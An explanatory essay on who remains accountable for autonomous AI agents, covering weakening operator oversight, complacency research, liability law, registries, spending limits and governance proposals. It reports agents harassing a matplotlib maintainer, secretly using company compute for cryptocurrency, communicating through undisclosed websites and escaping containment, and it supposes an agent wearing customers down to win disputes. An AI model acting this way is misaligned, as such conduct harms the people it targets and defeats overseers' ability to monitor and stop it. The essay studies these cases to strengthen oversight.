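| Purchases through Link | Rule, built into the software | None go through | Yes. Stripe plans to let customers approve spending in advance |
| Wallet with a standing limit | Rule, built into the software | Agent spends up to the limit while money lasts | Already weak, and weaker if the agent earns |
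| Cryptocurrency wallet whose key the agent holds | Technical | Agent spends while money lasts | Already weak. More sellers may accept x402 |
| Rented server | Technical, with a contract | Runs while someone pays | Partly. Agents can order servers, but the host can still switch them off |
| Model reached through its developer | Technical, with a contract | Works while someone pays and the developer allows it | Yes, as open-weight models improve |
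| Open-weight model on a rented machine | Technical | Works while the machine runs | The developer's control has gone, but the host's remains |
| Packing and posting goods | Technical | Stops the same day | No for mugs. A shop that sells only files never had this dependency |

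## Judging whether anyone is still in charge of an agent

The mug designer's name is on the server account, so she can switch her agent off whenever she likes. But she will do so only if she notices that something is wrong and still cares. A customer with a complaint can ask her to switch it off only if he can find out who she is.

Qu and colleagues argue that reliability and income together could leave an agent with no operator. But either one alone can weaken the operator's connection to the agent, and an operator can also lose contact with an agent that is neither reliable nor profitable.

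### Four ways the tie can weaken

An operator may stop checking her agent's work because it usually succeeds. She might read every refund in January, one in ten by June and none by December. This can happen whether or not the agent earns money, but the agent must be reliable, or at least appear so, because she judges it by the failures she happens to notice.

Income may keep an agent running after its operator loses interest. Suppose the shop sells printable designs, so nothing needs packing, and the designer takes a full-time job and forgets about it. To keep running, the agent then needs income or enough savings, but only modest reliability. Qu and colleagues leave human labour out of the costs that a self-funding agent must cover. A shop that relies on its owner to pack mugs unpaid could therefore meet their condition and still close the week she left.

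When several people share control of an agent, each may leave the checking to the others. If a single owner has a 50% chance of reading the agent's work in a given month, the work goes unread half the time. If three owners each have only a 10% chance, it goes unread 73% of the time. Control could also be split among thousands of holders of a cryptocurrency token that carries votes, each with too small a stake to bother reading the records. Or the agent might take instructions from other agents. All of this can happen even if the agent is unreliable and earns nothing.

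The operator may also be anonymous, in which case nobody else can ask her to stop the agent, even if she watches it closely. An agent doesn't need to be reliable or self-funding for this to happen, and anonymity was central to the best-documented case so far.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python, as a volunteer. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the library on the code-sharing site GitHub (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and he had set this task aside for beginners. MJ Rathbun, the agent behind the account, responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him personally.

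At first nobody knew who ran the agent. Shambaugh reported in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that it was still active and that no one had claimed it. He couldn't tell whether a person had ordered the hit piece.

Activity records showed that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that software was acting by itself at the time. The records didn't show who had set the software up or what instructions it had been given. The agent's comments didn't help, because in one it mentioned guidance from an operator but also claimed to have deployed itself.

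Six days after the attack, someone came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. Shambaugh relays the person's account of the setup. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, using OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent did. The operator supervised it mostly through replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* repeats this account and doesn't name the operator either.

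Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are one person's estimates, and he was the target. He points out that nobody can verify the operator's story.

The agent was unreliable and had no known income. Its code was rejected, and its posts contained obvious factual errors. If the operator is telling the truth, they planned light supervision from the start, rather than relaxing it as the agent proved dependable. The operator could apparently still stop the agent, since its account went quiet after Shambaugh asked for a shutdown. But for six days, no outsider could reach the operator, the only person who could stop it.

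### Agents said to be abandoned or independent

An agent nicknamed Sami seems at first to have outlasted its operator's interest. According to Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, a Japanese research team gave six agents $600 each and then abandoned them. Five ran out of money, but Sami was still running five months later.

The log *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned* (samiopenlife), apparently written by the same agent, contradicts this. It puts spending at exactly $30 a day, so $600 would last 20 days. If both accounts describe the same agent, somebody supplied at least another $1,720. Two publishing sites had also closed the agent's accounts, and a job market had rejected all its bids. An AI wrote the log, so the figures may be wrong, but they describe an agent whose sponsor could stop it by cancelling the daily budget.

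In September 2026 Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, shared an email from an agent called Pip that was looking for paid work to cover its computing costs. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes hiring Pip. At Sami's rate of spending, $8 would last a little over six hours. Bronsdon mentions iLands, a platform where people set up agents to run independently and accept commissions. If Pip runs there, the platform can presumably switch it off, regardless of who created it.

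Joint control is harder to document. The usual example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own cryptocurrency wallet. It has a known creator, although a paper quoted in the forum essay *ode to tunnel vision* describes agents of this kind as "free from human control". Buying the token it promoted gives people no say in what the bot does. Somebody also created a RATHBUN coin within two hours of the matplotlib story spreading online. Shambaugh thinks this was probably an opportunist. The coin's buyers could profit if the agent caused more trouble, but they had no power to stop the agent.

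Agents may also influence each other. Lacsina reports in *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* that researchers found thousands of agents had used an obscure German wiki as a message board. An operator whose agent acts on such messages is sharing control with strangers' software. But the messages alone don't prove that they changed any agent's behaviour.

Even a well-known operator may not know what its agents are doing. Currency's *AI spending money* reports that a security alarm went off at Alibaba's cloud division in late 2025. Engineers first looked for a hacker, then found that ROME, one of Alibaba's own experimental agents, was using the company's processors for activity that investigators linked to cryptocurrency. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) relays a Reuters report that outside investigators had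 traced OpenAI's agents to more than ten undisclosed websites. OpenAI may already have known about some of them. In both cases the operator was easy to identify, so people could ask it for an explanation.

### How attention changes when automation works

Psychologists studied inattentive operators long before AI agents existed. They use the term "complacency" for when an operator monitors an automated system less than they should and misses failures as a result.

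Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked 40 people to work in a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation caught far fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

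The second result suggests that if the mug designer glances at refunds while packing mugs, she may miss problems, as the people in that position missed failures. Setting aside an hour only for checking refunds might work much better, although a half-hour flight simulation is a weak guide to a year of running a shop.

A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises research in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems. In one study it covers, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the work by hand.

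Not every study finds that reliability is the cause. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested the prediction that people's minds wander more when automation is more reliable, but found no such relationship. The study had only 16 volunteers, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. People may also choose to stop checking without their minds wandering.

The most direct evidence on AI agents comes from an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check despite a hidden mistake. The instructions warned that passing the check didn't guarantee correct code.

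Participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 hidden mistakes, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. An operator's confidence is therefore poor evidence that she has checked the work properly, and the time she spent on it is more informative.

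This agent's first attempt was wrong in four of six tasks, yet people overlooked most of the hidden mistakes. People can fail to scrutinize even an unreliable agent's work because it looks finished.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of hidden mistakes they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice could also explain some of the rise.

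Over time, an operator might lose the ability to recognise mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who hand work to agents get less practice at the judgement that oversight requires. They also describe approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve one action after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Theirs is a position paper that draws heavily on research into older automation and chatbots, but the coding experiment supports one part of the argument. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If working with agents weakens people's programming, they will probably become worse at checking the agents' code.

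### Why reliability and income might strengthen control

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that reliable, profitable agents are slipping out of control. Reliability might even strengthen an operator's control, because an agent that always follows instructions carries out her wishes better than one she has to correct every hour. If the mug agent never breaks the $300 limit on stock orders, the designer controls its spending whether or not she is watching. She watches it less because it needs less watching, as would a bookkeeper who had made no mistakes in ten years.

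Income doesn't free an agent from its owner, because the money normally belongs to someone. Even *The Agent Economy* acknowledges that a person still holds the bank account or the keys. That person has more reason to watch a profitable agent than a worthless one. Qu and colleagues think early self-copying agents will probably share a wallet with their developer, or pay surplus earnings into one, because developers want the money. If all the copies depend on one shared wallet, the developer can restrain them by emptying it.

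Companies also run without one person overseeing every act. The head of a supermarket chain doesn't see individual refunds. Store managers, accountants and auditors each watch part of the business, and the company is responsible for all of it. On this view, an agent is one more member of staff, and a test of whether one person watches everything it does is a test that no large organisation would pass.

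It is reasonable to check a more reliable agent less closely for ordinary mistakes. Suppose the mug agent gets ten jobs in every 100 wrong and the designer catches nine of them, so one mistake gets through. An agent that gets one job in 200 wrong would let through half as many mistakes even if she never checked its work.

An agent can reliably complete a task in ways its operator wouldn't want. The mug agent could settle 99% of refund disputes, and raise profits, by wearing customers down until they gave up. Every report would show success, but the designer would be horrified. MJ Rathbun's main job was to find and fix bugs and propose the changes. Its personality file included the instruction "Don't stand down" but also one not to be an asshole, and the operator asked it to act more professionally only after the attack. People often discover what they want from an agent when they see it do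 something they dislike, so somebody has to look at more than the success rate.

Fidelity to the operator also doesn't protect anyone else. If the operator did order the attack on Shambaugh, the agent was perfectly faithful.

Income gives an owner a reason to watch the balance, but not necessarily to check how the agent earns it. A small profit also gives the owner little reason to pay for review. The mug shop netted $100 a month, so five extra hours of review at $25 an hour would cost more than the shop makes in a month. Someone with 50 such agents might read only the totals. A profit-seeking operator may also want an agent that is hard to stop. Qu and colleagues point out that account suspensions threaten developers' earnings, which gives developers a reason to make agents less dependent on any one platform. Other operators aren't interested in money and release agents as experiments, as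 MJ Rathbun's operator claimed to have done.

So far, though, the evidence on income supports the sceptics. Sami has a sponsor, Pip has a few dollars, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. An agent could keep running on its earnings after its owner has left, but none of these cases is an example.

The comparison with companies is partly persuasive. Nobody needs to watch everything the mug agent does, but in a supermarket an identifiable person sees each refund and can object to it or explain what happened. An unattended agent may do the work of the cashier, the manager and the accountant, so when its only operator stops looking, no colleague is left to notice a problem. A business can use agents without losing control if it makes a named person responsible for each check those employees would have made, which MJ Rathbun's operator did not do.

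The weakest step in the argument is the claim that all the other ties will then end. MJ Rathbun's operator could apparently shut it down, Sami's sponsor can stop paying, and publishing sites closed Sami's accounts without needing to know who was behind it. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) still classed a full escape from developers' control as hypothetical, although agents had already broken out of the environments meant to contain them.

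The conclusion that oversight can't assume one identifiable operator is better supported than the steps meant to lead to it. It was already true of MJ Rathbun, an unreliable agent with no known income.

### Five questions for three agents

These cases suggest five questions about any agent:

1. Who operates it, and could a stranger with a complaint reach that person within a day?
2. Who last read its work closely, and when?
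3. Who can stop it, and have they tried?
4. Who pays for it, and what would end the payments?
5. Who or what can change its instructions?

The table applies them to three invented agents. The first writes code for a programmer who reviews every change before her company uses it. The second is the mug agent, assuming the designer reviews its work once a month. The third resembles Pip, but has a cryptocurrency wallet and an unknown creator.

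| Question | Supervised coding agent | Shop agent with a monthly review | Wallet-holding agent with an unknown creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates it? | The programmer, whom a stranger can reach through her company | The designer, whom customers can reach through the marketplace | Unknown |
| Who last read its work? | The programmer, today | The designer, up to a month ago | Unknown |
| Who can stop it? | The programmer, who stops it most days | The designer, who has never tried, and the server's host | The host, and perhaps the creator |
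| Who pays? | The company, until it cancels the account | Customers and the designer, until the money runs out or her card expires | Customers, and perhaps the creator |
| Who can change its instructions? | The programmer and her colleagues | The designer | Unknown, and perhaps the agent itself |

Someone is clearly in charge of the coding agent, but the answer to the second question needs checking. The people in the coding experiment also supervised an agent, and they missed most of its hidden mistakes. The programmer's company could look at how long she spends on each change and how many mistakes she has found. If she approves 50 changes in an hour, her review probably adds little.

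The designer is in charge of the mug agent too, but she may find out about a problem late. Suppose the agent handles 40 refund requests a month and starts getting one in ten wrong. She reads ten of them at her monthly review. If she recognises a mistake 39% of the time, as people did in the coding experiment, she has about a one in three chance of catching the problem at each review, so it will take her three months on average. Reading all 40 would raise her chance to about 80%. Refunds may be easier to check than code, and she can test how well she spots mistakes by planting a few wrong refunds in the records and counting how many she notices. She should also try stopping the agent once, on a quiet day, to make sure she still has the password and no second copy keeps running.

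The wallet-holding agent may still have someone in charge, even if we don't know of anyone. Its creator might read every email it sends or might have forgotten it months ago, and the two can look the same from outside. The wallet may offer a clue, because most blockchains let anyone see the payments into an address. Regular transfers from one address suggest that someone is still funding the agent. Irregular payments from many addresses suggest that customers are paying it, although its creator could imitate that pattern. A change in the agent's behaviour after a complaint is weaker evidence that someone is watching, since the agent may be able to edit its own instructions.

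If this agent sends someone a harmful email, the email provider can close the agent's account and the host can shut down its server, even if nobody knows who created it or whether anyone is still in charge of it.

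## Choosing who answers for an agent and how it is overseen

Switching off a harmful agent doesn't compensate the people it has already hurt, so they need somebody to sue. They can usually sue whoever is using the agent, because the law treats the agent's actions as the user's own.

### Contracts an agent makes

Suppose the mug agent agrees to sell a café 50 mugs for $16 each while the designer is asleep. In almost every US state, the deal can bind her. Massachusetts's version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 14*) lets software form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that 49 states have adopted the act and suggests that it covers purchases by today's AI agents.

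The act also protects people who make mistakes when dealing with software. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) cites a section that lets customers reverse a transaction if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct an error. A customer who types 20 mugs instead of 2 may be able to cancel, unless the mug agent asked him to confirm the order.

The UN's trade law commission has published a Model Law on Automated Contracting, with a guide for lawmakers, for countries that want clearer rules (UNCITRAL, 2025). It attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. That person can't disown the action merely because the outcome was unexpected. The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it.

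An optional article adds an exception for unexpected offers. Suppose the mug agent offers 500 mugs for 20 cents each. The buyer can't rely on the offer if the designer could not reasonably have expected it and the buyer knew, or should have known, that the designer didn't expect it. The exception would not protect the designer at $16 a mug, because that price looks like an ordinary discount. She could also lose its protection at 20 cents if the agent had made two absurd offers earlier that month, because she could then have expected a third.

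### Harm to other people

Lawyers have looked for rules about harm caused by AI agents in agency law, which governs people who act for others, such as employees and brokers. Agency law fits AI agents poorly because its standard definition, quoted at the start of *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), describes one person agreeing that another person will act for them. An employer also pays for an employee's wrongful act only if the employee broke a legal duty, and software has no legal duties. LawAI, a legal research institute, discusses two possible solutions to this second problem. Lawmakers could give AI agents duties of their own, or courts could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken a legal duty.

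Courts can often hold an agent's operator directly responsible. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused his claim and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02.

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The legislature passed the law as AB 316, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), found no examples of a defendant succeeding with this argument, so the law mainly prevents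 a future problem.

Suppose the mug agent posts a false claim that a rival's glaze contains lead, and the rival loses sales. The designer can't blame the agent, but the rival still has to prove his case, which probably means showing that she was at least careless. She can reply that a supplier misled her, or that nobody could have foreseen the mistake. Two business groups that opposed the bill, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that it would exclude such evidence, but the final text expressly allows it. If a careful operator's agent does something unforeseeable, the victim may get no compensation.

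The EU's AI Act places duties on deployers, meaning those who use AI systems for anything other than private, non-professional purposes. If the act classes a system as high-risk, its deployer must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep its logs and report serious incidents. These duties don't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new start date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.

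The act's list of high-risk uses includes selecting job applicants but not selling mugs. If Mona, the agent that runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, were choosing staff in December 2027, the company would probably have these duties.

### When there is nobody to sue or nothing to collect

All these rules depend on identifying a person to hold responsible. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer, came forward only anonymously. A victim can ask a court to order websites and hosting companies to hand over their records, but someone who has lost $5,000 won't spend $10,000 to find out whom to sue.

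California's law also covers developers, who are easier to find and usually richer. But the victim would still have to show that the developer was legally responsible for the harm. That would be difficult if the operator had switched between several companies' models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

A different problem is that an operator with little money may spend too little on safety. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the mug agent will cause someone a $50,000 loss. The expected harm is $1,000 a year, but the designer has only $3,000 to lose, so her expected cost is $60. A safety check that costs $200 a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 but save her only $30. If she thinks only about money, she won't buy it, even though the law makes her fully responsible.

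### Identifiers and registration

An agent identifier is a code attached to something an agent does, such as a purchase or a message. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes using identifiers to link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of a system its own identifier, as is done for each Boeing 747. Someone harmed by the mug agent could then report that agent, and its host could stop it without affecting thousands of other shops that use the same model.

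An identifier leads to a person only if a registry connects the two. AI Frontiers describes a design in which an outside registry records which person or company is behind each agent, but gives everyone else only a pseudonym. The pseudonym works like a licence plate, which identifies a car without displaying the driver's name.

If the agent MJ Rathbun had been registered, Shambaugh, the programmer it attacked, could have complained to the registry on the first day. But its operator wanted to stay anonymous and had no reason to register unless GitHub refused unregistered agents. Registration therefore depends on websites turning unregistered agents away. It can also fail when someone registers under a false name or steals an identifier, a risk that *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) acknowledges.

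Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that creating registers is as much a job for law as writing rules about conduct. Little of this infrastructure exists so far. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US government has no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes its own registration scheme, describes the EU's registration requirement as a first step, but that requirement covers only providers of certain high-risk systems.

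### Signed delegation from a named person

Many people who want an agent to use an account give it their password. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, reports that some insurance companies have agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If one of those decisions is unlawful, no one can tell from the records whether the adjuster or the agent made it.

With signed delegation, the designer would use a cryptographic key to sign a statement of what her agent may do, such as buy mugs from two named suppliers until 31 March. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), a supplier should be able to check whether it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent represents, and whether that person has permitted the action.

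Payment companies have begun to build this. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user's signed authorisation covers only a purchase with particular contents, and a Visa system that authenticates agents to merchants. The tools for consumers are less advanced. A signature proves only that the designer authorised the agent when she signed. She may since have forgotten about the agent or had her key stolen.

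### Spending limits and permissions that expire

The designer must approve orders above $300, but ten orders of $290 would cost $2,900, nearly all her savings, without needing her approval. A monthly spending limit would close this gap if software checked it before every order. If the agent placed two orders at the same moment, each could fit within the remaining budget even though together they exceeded it. The protocol in *Provable Authority* prevents this by reserving part of the budget for each order before letting it proceed.

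Unlike the designer's bank card, a 30-day permission soon ends unless she renews it. The expiry date won't help if she renews the permission without reviewing it, or if the agent can renew it for her.

Withdrawing permission can fail to stop an agent that several people have authorised. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that keeps a shared agent available as long as one independent authorisation remains valid. If a business partner had also authorised the mug agent, the designer might not be able to stop it by withdrawing her own permission.

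### Deposits and insurance

A deposit provides money to compensate victims and puts the operator's own money at risk. In the earlier example, if the designer had to deposit $20,000, she would have $23,000 at risk, including her savings. The $200 safety check would then save her an expected $230, so it would be worth buying.

The deposit would still cover less than half of a $50,000 loss. It would also be expensive for a small shop. At 4% interest, tying up $20,000 costs $800 a year, and the mug shop's profit is only $1,200 a year.

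Insurance can cover the whole loss without tying up that money. If the insurer charged only the expected loss, the premium would be $1,000 a year, or $500 with the safety check, so the designer would have good reason to buy the check. But this works only if the insurer can tell careful operators from careless ones, which is difficult with so little data on how often agents cause harm. A policy may also exclude harm caused by AI. A few insurers have offered cover for AI errors since 2025, but no general rule requires an agent's operator to buy it.

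### Duties on model providers, hosts and payment companies

Duties on these companies, called intermediaries, can work even when nobody can find the operator. But a host usually can't see what an agent is doing, so it may not know which agents to stop.

Automatic detection could close many innocent businesses. Suppose a host runs 100,000 agents, of which 100 are harming someone. A detector catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which is 999 agents. If the host shut down every flagged agent, about eleven in twelve of those shut down would have done nothing wrong. Requiring the host to investigate complaints would reduce this problem, although a competitor could file a false complaint against the mug shop.

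Some intermediaries already have relevant duties. Banks have to identify their customers, and under the INFORM Consumers Act, US online marketplaces have to verify sellers who make at least 200 sales of new goods, totaling $5,000 or more, in a year. The mug shop sells 1,440 mugs a year for $28,800, so the requirement applies to it. The marketplace also has to ask such sellers at least once a year to confirm their details, and suspend those who don't reply. This would eventually reveal that a designer had abandoned her shop, unless her agent replied for her.

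### A named successor

The designer could also name a successor to stop the agent if she is ill, dead or unreachable. The successor needs working access, a way to learn that something is wrong, and enough knowledge to stop the agent without making matters worse. This arrangement requires little except the successor's time. It fails if the successor loses the password or assumes that the designer is still watching, and a dishonest successor could misuse the access. Letting the successor pause the shop but not spend its money reduces that risk.

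The table compares the tools.

| Tool | What it needs | Who bears the cost | Main way it fails | In use in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier and register | Websites that refuse unregistered agents | Operators and registries | Harmful agents never register | No general register |
| Signed delegation | Sellers that check signatures | Sellers and payment companies | The signer's key is stolen, or she stops paying attention | For some payments |
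| Spending limits | Software that the agent can't change | Operator, who must approve exceptions | Many small orders add up | Yes, in several agent wallets |
| Expiring permissions | A person who reviews before renewing | Operator, in time | Renewal becomes automatic | Yes, mainly in business software |
| Deposit | Someone to hold the money and decide claims | Operator | Too small for a serious loss | Mostly a proposal |
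| Insurance | An insurer that can price the risk | Operator | The policy excludes the harm | A small, voluntary market |
| Duties on intermediaries | A complaint or a reliable way to detect harm | The companies, then their customers | Innocent agents are closed, or harmful ones move abroad | For banks and marketplaces, less so for hosts |
| Named successor | Working access and a warning | Successor, in time | The successor doesn't notice | Up to each operator |

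### Guidance from NIST and Singapore

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spent 2026 consulting on how to identify agents and control their access, starting in February with a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses.

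NIST's *Back to the Future*, an article drawing on those responses, recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system operating it. The credentials should be short-lived and cover only what the agent needs. NIST also mentions letting people approve a plan in advance to reduce approval fatigue. For example, the mug designer could approve next month's stock list once and see only the orders that depart from it.

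Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, gives more detailed guidance in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework advises organisations to record every agent in one central system and give it permissions that expire. It says nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Where possible, organisations should use software to block forbidden actions rather than rely on the agent to follow written instructions. The framework also suggests tracking how often and how quickly people override an agent, to check that they are really supervising it.

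One weakness of the framework is that it lets an organisation tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. If one agent answers to another, which answers to a third, the records may never lead to a human. An operator who follows the framework should make sure every such chain ends with a named person.

IMDA's most useful example for a small operator comes from Dayos, a software company whose agent handles requests to its IT department. Dayos sorted the requests by how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the work. The agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a repair that an engineer has to approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

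Both documents are guidance, so MJ Rathbun's operator would not have had to follow either. They are also written mainly for organisations. NIST acknowledges that consumer agents are harder to deal with, because a business may not be able to tell a customer's agent from the customer.

### Four positions on who should answer

Some researchers think developers should not build the agents for which it would be hardest to hold anyone responsible. Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as users give up control. They object to systems that can write and run new code without human constraints. Their best example is from 1980, when US warning computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on the way. People checked other systems and averted a disaster that no deposit or lawsuit could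 have made up for.

The main objection is that such a rule would be hard to apply, because definitions of full autonomy differ, and harder to enforce. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also opposes full autonomy, but defines it as the ability to develop one's own objectives. If the mug agent wrote a program to sort its orders and ran it unchecked, it might break a rule based on Mitchell's definition, but not one based on this definition. Enforcement would be difficult because anyone can assemble an agent from free software and an open-weight model, so a ban on development would mostly restrain companies that chose to comply. Risk also depends on what an agent can do, as well as on its autonomy. An unsupervised agent that can only refund a $20 mug is less dangerous than a supervised one that controls a power station.

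A less restrictive position is to allow autonomous agents but make a person responsible for each one. Shavit and colleagues proposed this in their 2023 OpenAI paper, and IMDA takes the same approach. The case for it is strong because the law already works this way, people can be sued and fined, and an operator who expects to pay for an agent's mistakes has reason to prevent them.

But the person whose name is on the agent may not control it. Someone could pay a stranger with no savings to register 50 agents. Even an honest operator shares control with others, such as the company that trained the model. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for these hidden influences and needs adapting. The mug designer might have to pay for a mistake that only the model's developer could have prevented. If she could recover her costs from the developer,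 both would have reason to be careful.

Duties on intermediaries work better when an agent's operator is missing, because every documented agent has depended on some company for computing, accounts or payments. Desai and Riedl suggest that the interfaces through which software requests services arguably provide stronger control than the law has over a human agent. A shop's server can block a request that it doesn't allow, whereas a human employee may ignore an instruction.

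These duties also give intermediaries power over everyone, including people who have done nothing wrong. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, raises this concern in discussing a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose agent shops for users. If each platform sets its own rules for agents, it can keep out rivals as well as harmful software. Intermediaries in another country may also ignore these duties. The duties would be easier to defend if companies had to give reasons for closing an account and let the owner appeal.

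The most radical proposals would give some agents limited legal standing. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that advanced AI systems should be able to hold property and make contracts. They reason that a system that stands to gain from dealing with people has less reason to fight them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* proposes putting agents' computing resources and money into registered companies called A-corps. Courts could then seize those assets or make their use conditional on obeying the law, and people harmed by an agent with no owner could still claim against the company's money.

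In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes a milder version with three levels of registration. Some agents would get only a number, while operators would have a reason to register more fully because they would get legal protections such as limited liability. Those protections could also make it harder for victims to collect damages. An operator could put each of 50 agents in its own company holding $500, and anyone harmed by one agent could then recover at most $500. Werbach relies on courts as a backstop, since they can sometimes hold a company's owner liable, but this works only if someone can find the owner.

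An agent that expects to break the law also has no reason to put its money in an A-corp, where a court can take it. The proposal's answer is that agents need computing, and that control over computing gives the law leverage. This is true only if hosts refuse to serve agents outside the system, so the proposal also depends on duties for intermediaries. Desai and Riedl also doubt that incentives and penalties designed for people are the right way to control software.

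The US states of Idaho and Utah passed laws denying personhood to AI, in 2022 and 2024 respectively. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property or managing companies. The California Senate committee quoted a legal scholar's warning that personhood could let those who profit from AI avoid liability for the harm it does.

Software may be able to control a company, which is a legal person, even if the law denies personhood to the software itself. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has argued that a founder could create a US limited liability company, write an agreement that requires it to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. Other scholars dispute this reading of the law, and many state laws dissolve a company after 90 days without members. Such a company would also struggle to open a bank account, because the bank has to identify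 a person who controls it. *The Agent Economy* concedes that shell companies and trusts still depend on human directors or beneficiaries.

On the present evidence, the best choice is to keep a responsible person behind each agent and give intermediaries duties for when that person is missing. This approach uses existing laws and companies, and it would have helped in the MJ Rathbun case. Legal standing would be useful mainly for an agent with its own money and no owner, and no documented agent fits that description. A ban could still make sense for the few uses where one mistake would be catastrophic.

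### Choosing tools for the mug shop

The mug designer is easy to find and wants the shop to behave well. Her main risks are that she won't notice a problem, that the agent will spend money she can't afford to lose, and that she won't be able to pay someone it harms. She can set up most of the protection herself.

She should start by giving the agent its own credentials instead of her password, wherever the marketplace and her suppliers allow it. She can then tell from the records which actions were the agent's, and she can withdraw its access without locking herself out. Where a company doesn't offer separate credentials, she can have the agent prepare each action and complete it herself.

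She should keep the $300 limit on unapproved orders and add a monthly limit of $1,200, which is a little more than the shop normally spends on mugs, postage and its server. Refunds and breakages usually cost about $120 a month, so a limit of $200 on refunds would leave some room for a bad month. The payment software should enforce these limits, because an agent can misread or forget an instruction in its prompt.

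Using Dayos's method, she can let the agent answer questions and issue small refunds alone, since she can correct most mistakes later. It can propose new suppliers and public statements about other businesses, but she should approve them. It should not be able to raise its own limits, renew its own permissions or edit the records she uses to check it.

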